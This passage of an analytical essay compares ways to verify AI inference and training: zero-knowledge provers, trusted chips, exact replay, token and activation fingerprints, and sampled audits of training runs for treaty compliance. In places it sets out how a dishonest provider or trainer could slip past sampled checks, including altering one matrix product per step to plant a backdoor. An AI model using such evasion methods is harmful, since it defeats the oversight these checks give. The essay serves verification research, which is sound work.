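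Most of this effort delays proofs without raising their overhead. If a provider releases a new design every few months and then needs several months to adapt the prover, its customers can verify only older models. The provider could avoid the delay by developing the model and the prover together, or by having AI write the new circuits and their Lean proofs. New weights for an existing design are much easier, since FlashProve can commit to them in 39 minutes.

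Some new designs raise the overhead, as mixtures of experts can, because they let the model skip computation that the prover still has to do. Developers choose designs mainly to make models better and cheaper to run, so they will probably keep adopting architectures that weren't designed with proving in mind.

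## Can training be proved as cheaply as single answers?

A training step starts with a forward pass, like the one that produces an answer, but then changes the weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 3. For an input of 2 it outputs 6, but the target in the training data is 5. The backward pass multiplies the error, 1, by the input to get the gradient, 2, which indicates how to change the weight to reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers the weight to 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8.

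In a language model, each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one to compute the gradients of the weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about three times as many multiplications per token as running the model. The ratio of proving work to plain computation needn't rise, because both grow.

Other parts of training do make proofs harder. The provider of a finished model can commit to its weights once, but the weights change at every step of training. Adam, a common update rule, also takes a square root and a division for every weight. The proof has to show that the trainer used the declared data in the declared order. If thousands of chips share the work, it also has to show how they combined their partial results.

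The largest training runs can have millions of steps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The trainer has to run them in order, but the prover can work on many at once because it already has all the intermediate values. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for networks with tens of millions of parameters, uses this parallelism to combine proofs of different layers and steps. A longer run therefore increases the computation needed for the proof more than the time needed to produce it.

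### Proving a fine-tuning step

Early proofs of training were slow even for small networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced a system called Kaizen. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) brought such proofs to large language models by covering only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The original weights stay fixed, so the trainer can commit to them once. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.

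Xia and colleagues list VeriLoRA's published proving times as 122 to 249 seconds per training step on one A100, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step takes without a proof. In their own tests the ratios were much higher, up to about 11,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model. This is puzzling because the proofs took a similar time, 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens.

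The difference seems to come from the time used for the plain step. A ratio of about 11,000 implies that this step took 0.023 seconds. But even without gradients for the fixed weights, it needs about 57 trillion operations, which would take an A100 at least 0.18 seconds. The 0.023 seconds therefore can't cover the whole model. Dividing 253 seconds by 0.18 gives an overhead of at most 1,400, close to the published figure.

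The inference prover zkLLM, which uses the same kind of commitment, had an overhead of roughly 2,200 times, so a fine-tuning step was no harder to prove than a forward pass, relative to the plain computation. VeriLoRA still uses the large fields and elliptic curves that the fastest inference provers no longer use, so training proofs may improve similarly.

Small fine-tuning jobs are already affordable to prove. Proving a thousand training steps, each on one 2,048-token text, would take about three days on a single GPU and cost around 180 dollars at 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour. Larger batches would cost more. In Xia and colleagues' tests, checking took about 40 seconds per step, so the verifier would need another 11 hours.

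*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid that long check by folding the proofs of all steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB. The paper reports that checking the certificate takes under 0.2 seconds and proving a LoRA step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. However, Xia and colleagues found no model size in the paper, so these times are little help in estimating the overhead.

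### The price of a whole run

According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), an earlier survey reported an estimate that proving full training from scratch would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. The survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers ways for states to check one another's AI development.

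At that overhead, proving a 100-million-dollar training run would cost 50 trillion dollars. With VeriLoRA's overhead of about 1,000, the cost would be 100 billion dollars, and with an overhead of 80, close to FlashProve's for inference, it would be 8 billion. No developer would pay even 8 billion. An overhead low enough to make proving one reply in 1,000 affordable is still far too high for proving every step of a run.

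A developer can avoid the computation needed to prove every training step by proving something about the finished model instead, or by proving only a sample of the steps.

### Auditing the finished model

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor picks the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score without revealing the weights.

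Proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took, because the proof covers only forward passes. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 131 seconds on one A100 and checking the proof takes under half a second. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

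This proof establishes much less than a proof of training would. It shows that the committed weights reach a certain score on certain texts, but not how the developer obtained them. The developer could have stolen the weights, trained them on forbidden data or used ten times the declared computing power, and the proof would still be valid.

Some tests give indirect evidence about training. If a model predicts a document suspiciously well, for example, the document may have been in its training data. Auditors who care mainly about what a model can do may need only such tests. But checking compliance with a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data requires evidence about the training run itself.

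In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explore an intermediate approach in which the trainer proves that a model is close to the best one for its data, regardless of how it was trained. This is hard to apply to large language models because nobody knows what their best weights are.

### Recording the run and proving samples

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose keeping a tamper-proof record of the whole training run and proving only randomly chosen pieces of it.

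1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer proves one full step on them. This ties the description to a computation that the trainer's machines really performed.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of values in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The trainer publishes the hashes in a chain, so it can't change earlier ones later.
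3. A device on the cables between servers hashes the messages that pass through them. Without this independent record, the trainer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
4. The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only once the record is complete. The seed determines which steps, layers and values the trainer has to prove.
5. The trainer reloads the stored weights, reruns the chosen steps, and proves that the chosen values match the hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic.

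The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so the trainer doesn't have to switch to an integer model. A zkVM splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits and checks every rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the equations a proof has to satisfy.

This choice rules out the sumcheck shortcut for matrix products. Sumcheck regroups the terms of a sum, which changes the rounding, so even an honestly computed result would fail the check. The prover instead recomputes single entries of the product in the GPU's own order. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one entry can be a sum of 16,384 terms, and recomputing it takes about 1.5 million constraints.

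Checking every entry this way would take about 5.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> constraints per step, so the auditor picks 4,605 entries from each product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>4,605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If only one entry in a product of 2,048 by 16,384 is wrong, the auditor has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of finding it.

### What the record would cost

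The table gives the estimated costs for a 100-million-dollar run of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program |
| Storing weights for 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the samples | About 0.33% | Estimate |
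| Total | About 2–10% | |

Determinism adds the most overhead. The rerun has to reproduce the original hashes bit for bit, so the GPUs must add numbers in a fixed order, which is slower. The slowdown was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. It comes mainly from the backward pass through attention and grows with text length, so the overhead for longer texts could exceed the range in the table.

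The measurement also leaves out tensor parallelism, which large runs often use to split each matrix product across several GPUs in a server. The best available deterministic setting for combining the GPUs' results reduces the bandwidth between them by 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could make each step take 6 to 10% longer. They expect most of the delay to overlap with other work and hope to remove it with a custom program, but they haven't tested either in a full run.

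The hashing estimate is optimistic too. It assumes a better program than the current one, which slows training by 1.6 to 3.3%.

Storage needs stay manageable only because the trainer soon deletes the weights. One copy takes 810 GB, so 100 steps take 81 TB, but all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81,000 TB. The auditor therefore has to demand proofs before the trainer deletes the weights, or the trainer has to be able to rebuild any step exactly from occasional checkpoints.

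Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their overhead is about five orders of magnitude below the estimate in Baker and colleagues' survey. Most of the apparent gain comes from proving very little of the training, whereas the survey's estimate is for proving all of it.

### What the samples would catch

The 0.33% for proofs, or $326,000, pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass, 100 checks of a forward or backward pass through six consecutive layers, and 10 checks of full training steps. Proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000.

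Suppose a trainer falsifies 1% of the 100,000 steps. If everything in those steps is false, about 100 of the single-operation checks will fall on them, and the auditor will almost certainly catch the trainer. But the trainer might alter just one matrix product in each of those steps, perhaps to plant a backdoor. Each step has about 2,600 products involving weights, so if the auditor chooses at random, all the checks together have a more than 80% chance of missing every altered product.

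Proving 1,000 full steps would cut the chance of missing all the false steps to about 0.004%, but it would cost about $14 million, more than the rest of the scheme. A trainer who falsified a single step would still have a 99% chance of escaping detection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the result "detection-grade" verification.

The scheme is much better suited to enforcing limits on computing power, because a large violation leaves traces throughout the run. A trainer who uses twice the declared data must take half of it from outside the committed dataset, so seven random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing this. If the trainer used only 10% more data than declared, it would take 49 checks to reach the same probability. A larger model than declared wouldn't match the committed weights, and extra steps would show up in the network record. Peigné-Lefebvre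 and colleagues estimate that the proofs for such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but relies on developers to report their own totals.

However, the price of proving a full step looks too low. A 100-million-dollar run with 100,000 steps costs 1,000 dollars per step, so a 14,000-dollar proof would cost only 14 times as much as the step itself. That proof price assumes 2,048 tokens per step, but the paper puts the run at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At six operations per weight and token (a multiplication and an addition in each of the three products), that is about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 156 million per step.

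That matters because each weight's gradient is a sum over every token in the step. Checking the planned number of gradient entries over 156 million tokens would take about 2,200 times as many constraints as the estimate for the whole step, and cost roughly 30 million dollars. The auditor could instead check a single batch of 2,048 tokens, but that is about 1/76,000 of the step's tokens. Audits of computing power would be affected least, since they rely mainly on opening commitments and counting messages.

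### Three years or ten

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They contrast this with six to ten years, or 2032 to 2036, for custom verification chips. But the longer estimate also includes the time to certify the chips and install them across whole clusters. The proposal needs some new hardware too. In its stronger version, the auditor's device must hash traffic at more than 400 gigabits per second, and no open design for one exists yet.

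The paper lists thirteen open problems, and its timetable depends on coordinated progress. Three are especially urgent. The first is to build a deterministic backward pass for attention that adds less than 5% overhead. The second is to work out how the bytes on the network correspond to the values in the training record, which is difficult because NVIDIA's communication software has no stable format. The third is to prove the backward pass of a full language model in native floating point, which nobody has yet done. The target is a model with just one million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

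Hardware faults are another of the thirteen. GPUs occasionally compute a wrong value without reporting an error, and a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have about 100 to 1,000 such faults. An honest trainer would fail the check if the auditor sampled one, but rules that forgave such failures would let a dishonest trainer pass off deliberate changes as faults.

The design also covers only dense models in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. For mixtures of experts, the record would have to include the routing. In reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use after pre-training, the model generates its own training examples, so the auditor would have to check those outputs as well as the updates. The design also needs further work to cover runs spread over several data centres.

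The effort behind the timetable still looks small. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, one of the paper's co-authors asked for about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months of theoretical work. An implementation team would build the prototypes. By November 2026, Xia and colleagues were citing the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

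Parts of the design could be useful much sooner, because the record doesn't depend on proofs. Once training is repeatable and the trainer has committed to its intermediate values, an auditor with access to a secure facility can rerun a sampled step and compare the hashes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively favors checks in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature.

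## Will cheaper ways of checking AI remove the demand for proofs?

An auditor who can rerun a computation has little need for a proof of it, because rerunning it takes far less computation than proving it. Reruns and other checks that need less computation differ from proofs in whom the customer must trust and which kinds of cheating they can detect.

### Trusted chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that other software on the same machine can't read or alter. When the TEE starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The customer's device checks the signature, compares the hash with the published code's hash, and only then sends an encrypted prompt.

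NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that its Blackwell GPUs keep up to 98% of their normal performance in this mode. This is the seller's best-case figure, and Song cites larger losses for the older H100. Either way, the slowdown is small enough for commercial use. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes such services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the startup Tinfoil. Apple has since extended its service to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, according to Capital's *NVIDIA Confidential Computing va ajuta la extinderea Private Cloud Compute*.

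Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack uses a device that costs under $1,000 and can extract signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run a model outside any TEE. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it doesn't design its TEE product to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position.

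The company that operates the server can attach such a device, and that company may be the one the customer distrusts. A TEE protects well against outside hackers and curious administrators, but less well against a determined server owner.

The customer also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who controls its keys could sign a statement about software that never ran. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of a TEE to accept. A signed statement also covers only one virtual machine, and the same computer could run another beside it. A proof likewise doesn't show what else the computer ran. Gloria Z estimates that if a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hid 1% of its capacity this way, the hidden part would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

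### Rerunning the model exactly

Replaying a model's computation needs no special chip, but rounding differences can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different replies.

A provider can prevent this by making its software add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version of such software. DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 models, and EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports 1.8% extra delay in EigenCloud's own system.

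Cankaya found that many providers may not need special software. In tests with two common engines, results matched to the last bit whenever the GPU type, weights, software versions, division of work among GPUs and batch size were the same. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to log one extra number per step. The exceptions were a few programs for integer-quantised models, because these programs add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

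The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either, and can check a rival's GPU computations on a processor from a supplier it trusts. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million values it computed matched the GPU's. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) also reproduced large matrix products from three generations of NVIDIA hardware without an error.

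Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could do the plain arithmetic for a daily audit of 3,200 replies, each about 6,000 tokens long, from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as much computing. If 0.1% of all replies were false, the audit would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

That probability assumes that the auditor picks each reply independently, but the estimate uses 50 batches of 64. A provider that packed its false replies into 0.1% of its batches would have only about a 5% chance of getting caught. The auditor can avoid this by picking single replies from many batches. In Cankaya's tests, only the number of neighbouring requests made a difference, not their text.

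Exact replay has an advantage over the approximate proofs described earlier, because a cheater can't pass off tampering as rounding error. But the auditor needs the weights and the prompt. Cankaya's program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although repeated GPU runs of several such models matched exactly.

### Comparing words and activations

A statistical comparison can still work if the auditor and the provider use different software. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how engines choose words. The engine adds a random number to each candidate word's score and picks the word with the highest total. An auditor who knows the random seed can repeat this process.

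Suppose two words score 5.0 and 4.8, and the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The second then has the higher total, 5.4 to 5.3. If the reply contains the first word instead, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it contains a word with a total of 3.0, the gap is 2.4, which rounding could hardly explain. The auditor averages these gaps over many words and compares the result with the average for honest servers.

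More than 98% of words match exactly when the provider is honest. The method separates a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, which Cai and colleagues' text classifiers couldn't do. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect, about 1,000 to 5,000 for a model that stores its intermediate attention results in 8 bits. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different GPUs for one mixture-of-experts model, the standard version of the test did not detect a small change in the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

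The provider does no extra work, and the auditor can process the finished reply in a single pass. But the evidence applies to a batch of replies, not to any one of them, so the method is better suited to a customer who suspects the provider of using a cheaper model than to one who fears a single forged reply.

Activation fingerprints need far fewer tokens. TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. Activation-DiFR compresses the layer's thousands of values into a few random combinations and detects a 4-bit copy of the model from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, with an 8-bit key-value cache and different GPUs for the provider and the verifier, it matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 7.25 bytes per token rather than 32.

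These fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a small model, then run the right one over it once to get a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheater would gain nothing, because computing the fingerprint requires running the right model. But they also note that processing a known text is often 3 to 5 times as fast as generating it, so the provider could still save most of the cost. Token-DiFR would expose this, so the two methods work best together.

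### Opening a random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the commitments of a cryptographic proof but drops most of the checking. The client doesn't have to rerun the model or hold its weights.

1. The server runs the model and commits to every intermediate value, as well as to the weights.
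2. The client picks a random value in the output layer. The server opens it, along with all the values in the previous layer that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
3. The client recomputes the chosen value from the opened ones and rejects the reply if it doesn't match.
4. The client picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

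Suppose a value should be 4 times one earlier value minus another. The earlier values are 2 and 3, so the result is 5. A server that reports those values but claims 9 fails at once. It could instead report the earlier values as 3 and 3, which gives 9, but the first 3 is false and will fail its own check unless the server also falsifies something further back. The client follows only one of the two values, so it has an even chance of picking the false one.

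One path through a real layer with thousands of values could easily miss a small forgery. The protocol works because substituting a different model makes a great many values wrong. Paths are also better than checks scattered across the model because the discrepancies in the experiments appeared mainly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B. They report that proving takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for full proofs, and that checking a path always caught a substitution when the two models behaved very differently. Their formal guarantee covers only that kind of substitution, so it probably doesn't cover a 4-bit copy, which behaves much like the original. Several natural attacks of other kinds failed in their experiments, but they have no theorem covering those. The openings also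 reveal weights and intermediate values, so the basic version can't be used for a secret model.

A second protocol is for a client that can ask two servers, at least one of them honest. If their answers differ, the client repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one on which the servers disagree, and checks only that step. This takes about 20 rounds for a million steps, but someone has to pay to run the model twice.

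### The methods compared

| Method | Extra cost to the provider | Cost of a check | Whom the customer must trust | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | About 2–15% | Almost none | The chip maker and anyone with access to the machine | Physical attacks, work outside the TEE |
| Exact replay | One logged number per step, or a slower engine | One rerun, at least ten times more arithmetic on a CPU | Whoever holds the weights and reruns the model | Replies outside the sample |
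| Token-DiFR | None | One pass over the finished text | The same | Rare or very small changes |
| Activation fingerprints | A few bytes per token | One pass over the finished text | The same | Text that another model wrote |
| Random paths | Milliseconds per reply | A few openings | The source of the model's fingerprint | Small or carefully built forgeries |
| Full proof | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of prefill | About 20 seconds on a CPU | The source of the model's fingerprint | Replies outside the sample |

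### A design for rival states

Checking AI is hardest between two rival governments, because neither would rely on the other's chip makers or hand over its models. Replay is still Cankaya's tentative first choice in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, written in July 2026 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk.

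In this design, devices on the network cables hash all traffic, as in the training scheme described earlier. When the inspecting state challenges some of the hashes, the operator feeds the underlying data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. The facility contains three small clusters with different hardware and software. Each side trusts one cluster, and a third party trusts the last. All three rerun the computation, and the facility releases a verdict only if their results match.

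Inside a cluster, a simple, secure device can pass the heavy computation to an ordinary, untrusted GPU. The device gives the GPU the inputs but not the claimed result, so a compromised GPU can't just return the expected answer. The target is to add less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware, and to install the system within weeks or months using existing parts.

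Although the design keeps proofs as a fallback, its appendix suggests that they already take little enough computing power to be used on a sample of requests. In its example, 200,000 GPUs serve a 13-billion-parameter model. Another 100 GPUs running zkLLM, the 2024 prover, could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests were false. Two GPUs running at FlashProve's batched speed could make as many proofs of 1,024-token requests to a far larger model.

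The bigger obstacle is arithmetic, because replay can reproduce the floating-point results that the servers sent, while the fast provers cover integer versions of the model. Running a program like Cankaya's inside a proof would solve this, but according to the design, that is an open and intricate problem. Doing so would probably also rule out the sumcheck shortcut for matrix products.

The sealed room puts secret weights and customer data next to a computer that a rival state controls, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Every such room also needs guards, shielding and inspections. Proofs would remove this problem because the inspectors' devices would never handle the secret data.

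### Who would pay for proofs?

Much of the commercial demand for verifiable AI is demand for privacy. A TEE hides the prompt from the company that runs the server, which the usual kind of zero-knowledge proof can't do because the prover has to see the prompt to run the model. Businesses with sensitive data will therefore want TEEs however cheap proofs become, and the same chips give them evidence of which software ran. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one such product from an AI lab. Anthropic, which built FlashProve, has also worked on TEEs with the security company Irregular, as *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced.

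Even companies with blockchain roots often check AI with methods cheaper than proofs. The AI network 0G (2026) runs each request in a TEE and signs the reply. EigenCloud relies on repeatable results and accepts them unless someone challenges them.

Replay is also hard to beat for open models, but its advantage shrinks as more people want to check the same reply. Each person who trusts nobody else has to rerun the model, whereas one proof is enough for everyone. At Solberg's prices, a proof costs as much as about 50 reruns, so it makes sense for a blockchain with thousands of validators but not for a single customer.

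Customers can't rerun a closed model themselves. They can trust a chip maker, trust an evaluator who holds the weights, or ask for a proof. Most will probably accept one of the first two, since they already trust these companies with much else. The remaining demand for proofs would come from customers who have an unusual reason for distrust or who need strong evidence about one important reply.

Outdated estimates of proving time may also be limiting interest in proofs. Karvonen and colleagues repeat TOPLOC's mistaken estimate that a 2,000-token reply would take weeks to prove. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that proofs slow a model by several orders of magnitude. Five months later, FlashProve reduced the slowdown to less than two orders of magnitude.

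Checks that need less compute could also make proofs easier to adopt. A provider that adopts Token-DiFR has to fix how it turns seeds into random choices, which Sable also requires. Public registries of model fingerprints would help both TEEs and proofs. FlashProve's looser policy for ordinary replies already resembles a statistical check inside a proof, which lets a provider apply such a check without revealing its weights. A provider could also run everything in TEEs at about 2% overhead and prove one request in 10,000, which would add another 0.8% if proving takes 80 times the compute of the request itself. Stolen signing keys alone would then not be enough to hide widespread cheating.

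Most funding for AI proofs currently comes from investors, such as Attestable's backers, and from the research budgets of AI and blockchain companies. States may need the proofs most. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that without technical verification, an agreement on frontier AI would be a mere declaration. But states would not buy many proofs. At 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, the 11,000 daily proofs in the MIRI example would cost about 70 dollars a day with FlashProve. That is too little to support a company, so governments or AI developers would have to fund the research directly, probably before any agreement requires proofs.

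## What have forecasters predicted, and do their reasons hold?

Few people have published dated forecasts of what proofs will cost. The most specific comes from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who on 6 September 2026 gave probabilities for three cryptographic technologies together. They are SNARKs; fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it; and indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works while letting anyone run it.

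Buterin gave a 60% chance that all three eventually need less than 10 times the resources of plain computation, and a 33% chance that all three approach zero overhead. He gave no date for either forecast. He also saw a good chance that at least one, most likely SNARKs, gets below 10 times by the end of the decade, but "a good chance" could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain.

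### What the 60% implies for SNARKs

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that all three technologies get below 10 must give SNARKs alone at least 60%. The implied chance for SNARKs is probably much higher, because obfuscation has much further to go. If obfuscation had a 70% chance, SNARKs and FHE would both have to succeed in about 86% of the cases where obfuscation does, since 0.7 × 0.86 is about 0.6.

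According to Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026), the technology has to ensure that when two programs always produce the same outputs, nobody can tell which obfuscated version came from which program. A stronger goal, that the obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond its outputs, has been known since 2001 to be impossible.

The mainstream methods for obfuscation would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) describes a newer method, diamond iO, as much faster. Diamond iO still can't run in practice, and it relies on assumptions that cryptographers have tested much less. Buterin thinks a few more optimisations might make it usable for some purposes. Even then, its overhead would be far above 10.

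The joint forecast has become less likely to come true since September. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems faster than earlier methods, though only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin responded that the result affects the efficient kinds of FHE but not a very inefficient kind. If FHE had to use the inefficient kind, getting it below 10 would be much harder. Diamond iO might suffer too, because it runs its computation under FHE.

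Buterin now wants new building blocks, at least as a backup. One idea is to hide a program's logic gates inside an object of about a gigabyte and spread the work of hiding them over many computations.

None of this is a reason to lower the forecast for SNARKs, because Sable and FlashProve rely on hashing, not lattices. The 60% figure was always a weak guide to SNARKs because it depends so much on the other two technologies. The forecast for the end of the decade is more useful.

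### Below 10 for which computation?

A SNARK's overhead depends heavily on what it proves. Ron Rothblum, writing on the blog of the proof company Succinct, estimates that proving a program in a general-purpose zkVM takes 10,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as running it directly. A textbook chapter gives a much lower figure, 100 to 1,000 times, for the same kind of prover.

The two ranges may count processor time differently. a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* reports that Jolt, its zkVM, proves over a million processor steps per second on a 32-core machine. A single core running at 3 billion cycles per second could execute the program about 3,000 times as fast as Jolt proves it, which measures the extra waiting time. But the prover uses all 32 cores, so it spends about 96,000 core cycles on each step. This second figure, which measures total computing, falls within Rothblum's range.

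Provers built for one task do better. Rothblum describes Flock, which proves only batches of fixed circuits such as hash functions. On ten cores, it proves more than 660,000 steps of the hash function BLAKE3 per second. Each step handles 64 bytes, so Flock proves about 42 megabytes per second, or 4.2 per core. If one core can hash a gigabyte per second without a proof, the overhead is a factor of about 240.

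Language models are closer to an overhead of 10 than any of these because matrix products are easy to prove. A language-model prover with an overhead of 80 would have to halve it every 16 or 17 months to reach 10 by the end of 2030, about 50 months after FlashProve's release. A zkVM with an overhead of 10,000 would have to halve it every five months, and one with an overhead of a million every three. If Buterin's forecast comes true on time, it will probably be for computations that are well suited to proofs, and language models are among the best candidates.

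By some measures, the forecast has already come true. The ratio that Coinpedia quotes Buterin as preferring doesn't specify how busy the server is, and Sable's overhead for the same request can range from about 5 to about 74, depending on how the provider serves the model. People betting on the forecast would first need to agree on which plain computation to use as the baseline.

### Ethereum's plans for 2030

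Buterin made a looser forecast at a conference in Shanghai in October 2025. Coinlive reports that he expected blockchain and cryptography to become truly usable, scalable and low-cost over the next five to ten years. He didn't say what would count as low-cost.

He has since described in more detail how he expects Ethereum to use proofs. According to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026), by 2030 the network's computers would verify a SNARK instead of downloading and rerunning every block. The upgrades that depend on proofs would start after Hegota, an upgrade planned for 2027. The upgrade before Hegota has already slipped from the first half of 2026 to the fourth quarter.

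Ethereum could carry out this plan even with an overhead far above 10, because one proof replaces thousands of reruns. Routine proofs on Ethereum in 2030 would therefore show that the software was reliable and that many people trusted it, but not that an AI provider could afford to prove every reply.

### Promising but impractical

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have mostly been more cautious than Buterin. In 2025 and 2026, they usually judged zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. Baker and colleagues cited an overhead of about 500,000-fold for training, and Gloria Z cited several orders of magnitude for running a model. Cankaya kept proofs only as a fallback.

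These judgements are about readiness, and none gives a date by which proofs might become practical. The team that proposed recording a training run and proving samples of it, however, expects a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. It thinks such proofs are impractical because of the usual approach to them, and it sees no fundamental limit.

FlashProve soon outdated the cautious judgements about proofs of a model's output. The judgement that proofs of training are "impractical" still holds, because nobody has demonstrated anything close to a full proof of a large training run.

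A low overhead doesn't show that a system is ready, either. In November, ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* called the prover a laboratory tool because of its 72- to 94-fold overhead. That overhead is already close to practical for spot checks of one reply in 1,000. The prover's 1,024-token limit and the need to serve an integer model are better reasons to call it a laboratory tool. Infobae reports that Anthropic itself presents FlashProve as a research prototype.

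Companies that sell proofs have an incentive to exaggerate earlier pessimism. According to noze, Attestable says practical zero-knowledge proofs were considered impossible until it solved the problem. But zkLLM had already shown in 2024 that such proofs were possible, though too slow for most uses. Attestable also describes its 16,000-token cap and its conversion of matrix products to integers as temporary limits. Handling longer texts would mainly require more memory and time. Dropping the integer conversion would be much harder, because floating-point rounding breaks the sumcheck shortcut.

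### How earlier predictions turned out

Some past predictions about proving speed were too pessimistic. In his Shanghai remarks, Buterin said that about 50 GPUs could now prove Ethereum blocks as fast as the network produced them. He said that two years earlier, people had thought this was at least five to ten years away. That would have meant 2028 at the earliest, so the prediction was off by at least three years.

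This is a recollection, though, and people tend to remember predictions that make their field look good. A team can also gain speed just by adding GPUs, but here the cost fell sharply too.

An estimate for Jolt can be checked in more detail. BlockBeats published a Chinese translation of an essay, written before Jolt came into use, that worked out the overhead from the expected design:

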